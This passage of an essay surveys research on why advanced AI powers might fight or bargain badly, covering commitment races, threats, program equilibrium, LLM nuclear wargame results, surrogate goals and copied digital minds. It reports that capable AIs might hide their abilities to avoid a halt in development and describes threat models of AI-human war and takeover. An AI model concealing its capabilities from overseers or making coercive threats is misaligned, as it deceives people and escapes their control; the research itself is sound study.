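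Inspection alone does not solve commitment problems. If A could monitor all of B's data centers, it would see the shift in power coming, but war happens in the three-period example even though A foresees the shift. Monitoring helps only if B has also agreed to limit its growth or compensate A, and something holds B to the agreement. Clifton suggests that two AGIs might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, and that each might inspect a copy of the other to check the other's commitments.

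Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might still fight:

- An agent that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind rivals that don't.
- AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors.
- Some civilizations might be so complex that a rival could learn how willing they are to fight only by running expensive simulations of them, and it might be impossible to verify that they had disclosed everything.

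The first two reasons apply mainly to the early years of advanced AI, which is consistent with the danger being concentrated in the transition. The third could apply as long as rival civilizations exist. Partial improvements might also do harm. Clifton warns that agents whose commitments become somewhat more credible might make and carry out more threats.

AI-armed states would benefit less from all this than AI systems that govern themselves. A state could let a rival inspect the software in its weapons, but its willingness to fight would still depend partly on human leaders, whom the rival could not copy and examine. A state that handed decisions about war to an inspectable AI would be easier to trust, but its people would have to accept whatever the AI decided.

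### When the agents don't mind the cost

The explanations so far assume that both sides want to avoid the losses of war. Clifton considers agents that don't. A purely spiteful agent wants only to make its rival worse off. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. Such agents may not see conflict as a loss, and no amount of inspection would help prevent it.

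Clifton thinks these extremes unlikely, but milder versions also narrow the bargaining range. In the example with a prize of 100, if A values each unit B loses as much as each unit it gains, the smallest share it will accept rises from 50 to 60. If A cares only about harming B, it rises to 70, which is also the most B will concede, so there is no division that both prefer to war. Moderate spite on both sides can have the same effect. If A and B each value the other's losses as much as their own gains, the range shrinks to a single division, in which A gets 60.

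People might create spiteful preferences in AI systems by accident. If developers select systems for how well they do relative to opponents, a system can improve its score by harming an opponent at some cost to itself. An AI that learns its values from people might also pick up human biases toward conflict that those people would reject on reflection. Clifton suggests that developers look for and remove training environments that reward spite, provided this doesn't make the systems less competitive.

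### Wars between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the same model to ask whether humans and AI might fight. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He excludes much stronger systems because they would no more need to bargain with people than people need to bargain with ants. He also thinks AI systems could fight without a government of their own, as rebels do in a civil war.

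Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree unusually often about their odds of winning a war. People measure AI capabilities with tests, but nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning. Humans and AI have never fought, and might do so mainly over data and networks. They may also interpret the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI systems as mere tools may be certain humans would win.

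He also expects large shifts in power. AI systems improve as companies spend more on data and computing, and some abilities appear suddenly. AI that helps develop better AI could speed this up. Some compromises would themselves shift power. If people allow an AI to improve itself a little, it becomes better able to demand the rest, and if the AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes easier to coerce.

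Goldstein's last concern is that a limited war between humans and AI might turn into a total one. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often find such limits through *focal points*, which are obvious stopping places like a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Humans and AI may share few focal points. For example, an AI that has no cities would gain little from a mutual promise to spare them. Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and giving AI systems political rights or even territory.

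Only some of this applies to wars among AI systems. Power shifts are the closest parallel, since rival AI systems could also make sudden advances. Only relative power matters, so two rivals that double their strength together have no shift to fear. Uncertainty about untested weapons also applies, especially to states that can't see inside one another's AI. But two AI systems with similar training might interpret evidence similarly, and both would have data centers and power stations they could agree to spare. AI-armed states would still have cities, borders and the existing taboo against nuclear weapons.

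### When one side is far stronger

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines the case that Goldstein leaves out, in which AI is far more capable than people. He asks whether people would remain at least as well off as they were before AI. His answer is mostly about the terms of peace.

An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only while they have enough leverage. Their leverage is the output the AI would lose without their help plus the damage they could do if bargaining failed, and it has to exceed the share of resources they need. Suppose people need 20 percent, the AI would lose 10 percent of its output without them, and they could destroy another 15 percent. Their leverage is 25 percent, which is enough. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and the damage they can do stays the same, that damage falls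 to 1.5 percent of its output. Their leverage is then 11.5 percent, less than the 20 percent they need, so the AI would not accept any bargain that leaves them as well off as before.

In the bargaining model, such a large imbalance can produce peace on terrible terms. Suppose A has a 99 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that war would lose A only 0.1 but lose B 10. B would rather give up everything than fight, and A won't accept less than 98.9. They can avoid war, but B keeps at most 1.1. People could lose nearly all their influence over the future this way without a war.

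Mohseni discusses the objection that an AI that doesn't need people can leave them alone. He agrees that people lose nothing if the AI wants none of their resources. But an AI whose goals have no limit would want their land and energy, and might outbid them for both without violence.

Two of his other results also apply to rivals that are both artificial. In the first, people can halt the development of more powerful AI, and do so if they expect worse terms once it exists. The halt may leave both sides worse off, and the AI could prevent it by making a credible promise about the later terms. This is the commitment problem again, with a halt in development instead of a preventive war.

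In the second, people would halt AI development if they knew that an AI was highly capable. If hiding is easy enough and highly capable AIs are not too common, every such AI hides its abilities, even if it is well disposed toward people. A state or an AI power would have the same reason to hide a breakthrough if it expected its rivals to attack when they learned of it. Shifts in power would then also create private information, and frightened rivals might attack a power that had made no breakthrough.

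### Crises played by language models

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises. These models learn mainly from human writing. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had them run invented nations in a wargame. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in no reliable pattern, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

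In 2025, Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested newer models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with opponents that took advantage of them.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted each other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender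 to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.)

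At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident then escalated. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and attacks only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

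Some of the models' behavior in the games resembles the causes of war in the bargaining model. When a scenario involved a rising power and a declining one, the models reasoned in every game about acting before the balance shifted. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but usually went further than announced once it was using nuclear weapons. When it played against itself, each side considered the other highly credible, yet they still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and far more aggressive when a deadline meant certain defeat. But only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

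The game's rules explain some of the aggression. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so no division could leave both better off, unlike the one between 50 and 70. Some prompts also told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. Because the game rewarded escalation, the absence of concessions doesn't show whether the models would have accepted a good deal.

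Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler format. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers varied which country had to decide and how they described the situation. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version five times by choosing from a list of options, producing about 380,000 answers.

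In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or attacks in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect the countries' real policies.

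These results conflict with Payne's less than they seem to. His games had about 30 decisions each, counting both players. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of decisions, independently each time, about 45 percent of such games would include nuclear use. That is still far below 95 percent, so the rules and the interaction between players probably matter too.

The list of options also affected how cooperative the models looked. On arms control, Gemini and the Chinese model GLM declined to cooperate in about 70 percent of their answers. But when Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of the arms control questions with an extra choice, "None of the above," models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options didn't include.

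Neither study had human players for comparison, and Payne's has only 21 games. Developers have since released newer models, and later AI systems may differ more deeply, with lasting goals of their own and something real to lose in a war. The models in these studies couldn't inspect each other's code, exchange copies or bind themselves to a treaty, so the results are weak evidence of how often powers with those abilities would fight. A more relevant experiment would have AI players compete for a prize they could divide, in a setting where war would damage both sides. The players would be able to prove their strength and commit to a deal, and the experimenters would vary how quickly power shifted between them.

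## How the power to make binding commitments can cause bargaining to fail

AI systems that can bind themselves credibly might escape the commitment problems that lead some powers to fight. But the same ability lets them commit to unreasonable demands. If two agents do this before either knows what the other has committed to, there may be no deal left that both can accept. Clifton argues that no amount of credibility or openness removes this danger, because agents sometimes have to commit while still unsure of others' commitments.

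### The commitment race

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) applies this to AI systems that choose actions purely for their expected consequences. Such systems make threats when they expect the victim to yield, and they usually yield to credible threats themselves. This creates a *commitment race*, in which each system gains by binding itself to a demand before its rivals do, so that they have to give way.

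In the race to commit, who learns of whose commitment matters more than who commits first. An agent that discovers its rival's demand before making its own will adapt to that demand, and so lose. Learning about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, and so can thinking for a long time while the rival studies it. This gives agents a reason to commit while they still know little and have thought little about the consequences.

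Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might do this more than people do. A person can rarely make a lifelong vow on a whim, but an AI might be able to make one just by changing its code. Others may also find an AI's vow easier to believe than a person's, and some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

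Suppose A and B have 10 units to split and get nothing if they fail to agree. A has bound itself to accept no less than 7, and B no less than 5. Their demands add up to 12, so no split satisfies both and they get nothing, although both would have preferred a split of 6 for A and 4 for B.

A's demand can still be a sensible gamble. Suppose B will take whatever is left unless it has already bound itself to get at least 5. A can safely ask for 5, or it can bind itself to demand 7, which gets it 7 if B is not bound and nothing if B is. The higher demand is better for A if A thinks the chance that B is bound is below two-sevenths (about 29 percent).

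If A puts that chance at 20 percent, it expects 5.6 units from binding itself now. It could wait and find out more, but B might then bind itself to 7 and leave A with 3. If waiting gives A an even chance of 7 or 3, A expects only 5 units from waiting, so it commits without finding out more.

How often such gambles fail depends partly on how bad failure is for the agents. Suppose each agent either insists on 7 units or stays flexible. Two flexible agents get 5 each, a flexible agent facing an insistent one gets 3, and the bargain fails if both insist. If failure leaves both with nothing, and they settle into a pattern that neither can improve on alone, each insists 40 percent of the time and 16 percent of bargains fail. If failure instead means a war that leaves each of them 95 units worse off, each insists only 2 percent of the time, and one bargain in 2,500 fails. The prospect of war makes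 the agents much more careful, but only to the extent that the war would harm them.

Even a small risk of failure adds up over many bargains. If two agents each take a hard line in 10 percent of bargains, independently of each other, both will do so in 1 percent, and those bargains will fail. Over 100 independent bargains, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so if each pair bargained once, the chance would be about 85 percent.

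Most failed bargains would not be catastrophes. If one in a thousand failures caused an irreversible loss, 100 bargains per century would produce a risk of about 0.1 percent per century. That is small compared with most estimates of the danger from the AI transition, but a thousand times Shulman's guess for a robust state.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that bargains are independent. If 10 percent of powers take a hard line in every bargain and the rest never do, the chance that a particular pair ever clashes stays at 1 percent, however often they meet. The risk keeps accumulating only if new uncertainty about what rivals will demand keeps arising, for example because new powers emerge or there are new kinds of resources to divide.

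### Two ideas of a fair deal

Agents can make incompatible demands even if each wants only what it considers its fair share. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

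Both solutions are standard in game theory. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A and B are dividing 12 units. A can use all 12, B can use at most 6, and both get nothing without a deal.

| A's share | B's share | Product of gains | A's fraction of its best result | B's fraction of its best result |
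|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 35 | 58% | 83% |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 67% | 67% |

The Nash solution is 6 each, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 8 and B 4. B can argue that its limit doesn't prevent an equal split, so the limit is no reason to give it less. A can reply that an equal split gives B all it can use but gives A only half of what A can use. If A binds itself to demanding 8 and B binds itself to demanding 6, their demands exceed the total by 2. If each had adopted the other's standard, A would have demanded 6 and B 4, leaving 2 units unclaimed.

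In Kokotajlo's story, the AI systems make the fatal mistake early and fight much later. If binding commitments like theirs are permanent, the war would happen after the AI transition, but people may be able to prevent it only during the transition.

One possible remedy Clifton lists is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for how agents with different standards of fairness can bargain. An agent sometimes accepts less than it considers fair, but refuses often enough that the other side gains nothing by asking for too much. In the example, B thinks A deserves 6. If A demands 8, B accepts slightly less than 75 percent of the time, so A gets slightly less than 6 on average. About a quarter of these deals fail, instead of all of them. For this to work, B has to know how much A gains from each division, and A has to know B's rule before it fixes its demand.

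People still disagree about whether very capable AI would solve the problem without help. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

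### Why threats can be worse than missed deals

A threat is a commitment to do someone harm unless they give in, harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes her money and he loses customers.

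Threats can benefit the one making them even when they usually fail. Suppose Alice wants something from Bob that is worth 10 to her, and she would lose 1 by carrying out her threat. She gains on average if the chance that Bob gives in is above one in eleven. If that chance is 20 percent, she gains an average of 1.2 per threat and has to carry out four threats in five. If Bob loses 100 each time she carries one out, he loses an average of 80 per threat from the punishments alone.

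When a trade fails, the two sides lose at most what they would have gained from it, but the harm from carrying out a threat has no such limit. A few carried-out threats could therefore do more damage to the long-run future than a great many missed deals. A threatener also has a reason to choose whatever its target most wants to avoid, so an AI that cares about people is open to threats against people. Kokotajlo warns that if a well-meaning AI got into fights with other value systems, its makers might wish they had built a machine that cared only about paper clips.

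If Bob never gives in to threats and Alice knows it, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. But if she binds herself before she learns of his policy, she may have to carry out the threat anyway. The two may also disagree about what counts as a threat. A power that promises to arm unless its neighbor withdraws from a border might consider this self-defense, but the neighbor might see it as a threat and have sworn never to give in to threats.

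### Programs that read each other

AI systems might avoid some of these failures if each could read the other's code before acting. The simplest case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

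That program is fragile because one extra space in the other's code would make it betray. Later versions depend on what the other program does. One kind cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Another, which Caspar Oesterheld devised, usually simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result, but has a small chance of cooperating without simulating anything. That small chance stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

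The players must be able to read each other's code and be sure that it is the code that will run. Tennenholtz's original program also requires their code to be identical. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code or commitment strategies may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Rival states would find it especially hard to reveal the code that runs their weapons.

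Even perfect transparency doesn't settle who gets the larger share. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people whose AI assistants have to agree on one of three times for a meeting. The first time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get nothing. Each person expects the other to submit a program that backs down when it meets an inflexible one, so both submit inflexible programs. Each program can read the other, but neither will change its demand, so the meeting doesn't happen.

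*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models understand such programs. The researchers collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 percent after they replaced every name with meaningless text. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

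In a second experiment, they had pairs of agents, all running the model Kimi K2, write programs for the prisoner's dilemma and for a game about collecting coins on a grid. Some agents had instructions to deceive where it helped, and others to avoid deception and exploitation. Each pair played ten matches in a row, and between matches each agent could read its opponent's last program and revise its own. The researchers ran this ten times for each pairing. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to agents that exploited them. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and afterward relied more on the opponent's past behavior.

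These results suggest that models from 2025 could already do some of the reading that program equilibrium requires. But an error rate of 12 percent is high for an agreement that could prevent a war. If two agents independently misread each other that often, at least one would be wrong in about 23 percent of encounters. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but real agents may try much harder to hide what their programs do.

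### Secrets shared on conditions

In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) analyze a country that could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, who would also find its weak point. Suppose the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a rival would gain 4 by attacking the right one and lose 6 by attacking the wrong one. Guessing would lose the rival 1 on average, so it would not attack either place. After an inspection, it would know which place to attack and would gain 4. The country therefore refuses inspection, and the rival may start a war because it underestimates the country's strength.

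With conditional disclosure, the country admits inspectors only if its rival has bound itself to accept a settlement that fits the strength they find, and not to exploit the weak point. If there are more than two parties and one refuses to join, the others can share their secrets with each other and punish it without revealing anything to it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with these abilities, the parties can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could get under such punishment. These outcomes include every settlement that wastes nothing and meets that minimum. To sustain them, the parties need a way to verify secrets, commitments that can depend on one another, a random device they all trust, and the same initial estimates of how likely each possible secret is.

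Rivals with little contact may not share such estimates. The result also does not determine which of the many possible peaceful settlements they will choose. Each party may bind itself to insist on the one it likes best, which starts the commitment race again.

### A fallback for demands that clash

Parties that don't agree on what is fair can still try to make their disagreement less destructive. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two powers that would otherwise fight over territory could tell their AI representatives to draw lots instead, giving each side the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

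DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that *renegotiate*. Each program keeps its original demand and checks whether the demands clash. If they do, and both programs contain the same fallback, the programs use that fallback. In the meeting example, the fallback could be to meet at the third time, which gives each person a payoff of 1 instead of nothing.

The parties might then disagree over the fallback. To reduce this risk, each program can list a set of fallbacks it would accept, and the programs choose from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party does no worse than it would otherwise if it includes enough fallbacks to guarantee everyone a minimum. That minimum is the worst result a party could get from any deal that leaves no joint gains unused. The proof assumes that the parties can read each other's code exactly, share a rule for choosing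 from the overlap, and are confident that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

When A and B split 10 units, the worst such deal for A gives B everything, so A's guaranteed minimum is zero. If A insists on 7 and B on 5, they may still get nothing, even with the guarantee. But if incompatible demands would otherwise lead to a war that costs each side 95 units, the guarantee prevents that whole loss. The guarantee protects against destruction much better than against missed trade, and destruction matters more to the hazard.

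A fallback can also encourage agents to demand more. In the earlier version of Chicken, agents that would each lose 95 units in a war insisted on 7 only 2 percent of the time and got an average of 4.96. If a fallback reduces the loss from a clash to zero and the agents adjust to it, they insist 40 percent of the time and get an average of 4.2. Outsiders gain because there is no war, but the bargainers do worse and might refuse the fallback. To avoid doing worse, they would have to set their demands as if war were still possible.

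In the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that such methods can make conflict less harmful without changing anyone's bargaining power, but warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that rule these methods out. A suitable safe Pareto improvement may also be difficult to find. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only after the fact. For some settings, they give efficient methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but they prove that in others the question is NP-hard, which means that no known method answers it quickly in every case.

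### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose Bob instructs his AI to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as being as bad as her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat is just as likely to get her what she wants. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

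Alice has to know about the surrogate goal and believe that the AI cares about it. The harmless threat must also leave her no worse off than the original would. Bob and Alice don't have to agree on what is fair or on who is stronger. If the two threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her one by making his AI slightly less willing to yield to the original threat, but if she had never heard of the surrogate goal, she might then carry out that threat more often.

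Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They sampled 20 responses to each threat and counted a model as successful if it gave in to both kinds equally often.

Telling the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure with three separate steps. A model first detected a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. But GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting and gave usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

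The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check whether the models had come to care too much about preventing that. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and training changed them by about 9. The models were old, and no opponent chose which threat to make. The experiment shows that developers can make an AI respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a harmful one, but not that a hostile power would switch to the harmless threat.

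### Rewriting one's own goals

An AI could also make its commitments credible by changing what it wants. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that an artificial general intelligence might alter its own goals to become better at cooperating, making promises and resisting blackmail. For example, an AI that comes to value keeping promises for their own sake no longer needs anyone to enforce them. This works only if other agents can at least partly observe the AI's goals and treat it differently because of them.

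An AI can make its threats more believable in the same way, by acquiring a desire for revenge. If it comes to regard any share below 7 as worse than nothing, it has bound itself to reject such offers. Miller and his coauthors suggest that AI systems under intense competition might converge on nearly the same goals, those most effective at influencing other agents. Bargaining pressure could then cause value drift in every power, even if it never led to war.

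### How language models bargain

Experiments on language models show more ordinary reasons for failed or poor deals. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models bargain over several issues at once and told some of them what the other side wanted. Those models understood the information but didn't reliably get better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how much each side valued each issue. If later systems share this weakness, a bold first demand could win a better deal even without a binding commitment.

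In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group. One copy asked for a plan, another chose the one plan to put to a vote, and all three then voted. Unless all three agreed, each group received a fallback payment. In one game, the fallback payments were 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that would give the groups 51, 58 and 60 points. The first instead offered a plan that would give them 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted against it. The first group received 41 points, although another available plan would have given it 57 and also left the other two groups better off than under the fallback.

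The proposers offered a deal that benefited all three groups only 6 times in 60 games. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a random choice would have succeeded about half the time. When Ali showed the proposers how many groups would gain from each plan, that number rose to 31. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the group that stood to lose vetoed every other offer.

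In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed by majority vote, all at one group's expense. When all three groups had to agree, only 2 passed. In a multipolar world, an outvoted power may be able to fight, so a deal that a majority would accept might not keep the peace.

Ali's study is small, and its models could not make lasting commitments or threats. The proposers failed mostly because they didn't work out what the others would accept, and more capable systems should make that mistake less often. Greater skill may help less in a commitment race, because an agent can reason correctly from what it knows and still bind itself to a demand that its rival has already ruled out.

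## How copying digital minds changes numbers and power

The terms a power can demand from its rivals depend partly on how many minds work and fight for it. Humans need nine months to produce a baby and about two decades to raise and educate it. A copy of a digital mind that already knows its job can start work at once, and each extra copy costs only the hardware and energy needed to run it.

### How fast copying reaches physical limits

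If a population of digital minds doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime.

Energy eventually stops this growth. Suppose each mind uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. A population of one million minds that doubles every year would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 33 years, and the Sun's entire output after another 31. If each mind used a thousand times as much power, the population would reach each limit only ten years sooner. Matter would run short on a similar schedule. At one kilogram of hardware per mind, the total would weigh about three quarters as much as the Earth after 62 years.

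Digital minds could spread to other stars, but no faster than light. The volume of space within reach would grow at most eightfold each time the years since their departure doubled, which is far too slow to support a population that doubles every year. Copying could therefore overturn the balance of power within a human lifetime, but yearly doubling would end within about a century.

### Hanson's economy of emulated workers

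In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which copied minds do most of the work. He assumes that scientists learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. The resulting emulation, or "em," has the same skills and mental habits as the original person.

Hanson's earlier essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) illustrates the effect on wages with an emulated contract lawyer. She lets people copy her as long as she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. Suppose such lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the hardware for one costs $10,000 a year, and she would accept life on an income of $15,000. A new copy can borrow the money for its hardware and pay it back. Copying continues until the growing supply of lawyers pushes the wage down to $15,000. Lawyers who insist on more lose their jobs, even though the world employs more lawyers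 than before.

Wages would fall even if most ems refused to copy themselves on these terms, because a few willing ones could fill every job with their copies. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would drop to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. In a 2016 review of the book, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence. If subsistence costs $10,000 a year, an em would have $100 a year to spare in the first case and $5,000 in the second.

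Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. He bases this on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass and on how economic growth has sped up through history. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), replied that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it requires. If a population of a million minds doubled every month, it would need the Sun's whole output in a little over five years.

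The wage forecast depends on competitive markets and light regulation, which Hanson assumes partly to simplify the analysis. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. That now looks wrong, since AI agents can already do expert programming and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the argument about wages requires only that workers be cheap to copy, and Shulman and Bostrom apply it to digital minds in general. An AI system that wants no income could be even cheaper, because its owner would pay only to run it.

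Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar forecast for human workers. Technological progress might keep their wages up for a while. But investment can't produce more land or energy, and this scarcity makes it highly plausible that wages will eventually fall below human subsistence.

### Whether ownership and law could protect people

Low wages don't have to make people poor. Hanson expects total wealth to rise, so people who own shares or land could stop working and still get richer. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans kept just 1 percent of its income, they would have ten times the whole income of the old economy. Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson nearly agreed that humans would consume far more than they need to survive, while much more numerous machines earned only enough to exist.

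Law could also keep wages up. In io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson accepts that minimum wages are possible. But he thinks employers would evade them with hidden copies, and that stopping this might require draconian enforcement. In his 1994 essay, he prefers taxing copies and giving the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out.

Ownership protects people from poverty better than it protects their power. Humans with 1 percent of the world's income would rely on courts and armies that the other 99 percent paid for. Hanson replies that short people could murder tall people but don't, partly because they live and work among them and partly because nobody knows which group would be next. He therefore recommends fully integrating ems into ordinary society. This protection is weaker where digital minds live under separate governments, and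 Hanson notes that violence is more common between separated groups.

### Claims to money and votes

Humans could lose their income and influence even if everyone obeyed the law. Suppose a state pays 100 million citizens a basic income of $10,000 a year, and 10 billion digital minds then gain the same right. If the budget stays the same, each citizen gets $99 a year. That might be enough for a digital mind, but no human could live on it. Shulman and Bostrom add that dividing the money according to need would favor digital minds too, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

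They argue that equal voting rights would also give digital minds control of taxes, benefits and property law. One vote per mind favors whichever faction copies itself most. A faction with 10 million of a country's 100 million voters would have 160 million votes after four doublings, against 90 million for everyone else. It might not need more computers to do this, because Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. On that estimate, hardware that runs one mind at a thousand times human speed could instead run a thousand voters at human speed.

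Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share one vote with their copies. The faction would then keep 10 percent of the vote however often its members copied themselves. But it might supply most of the country's workers and soldiers, and it could then easily defeat the majority that outvoted it. Hanson thinks that "one em one vote" would work badly and that votes weighted by speed might be feasible, although they would require intrusive monitoring. Since speed depends on hardware, weighting votes by speed comes close to giving the most votes to whoever has the most computers.

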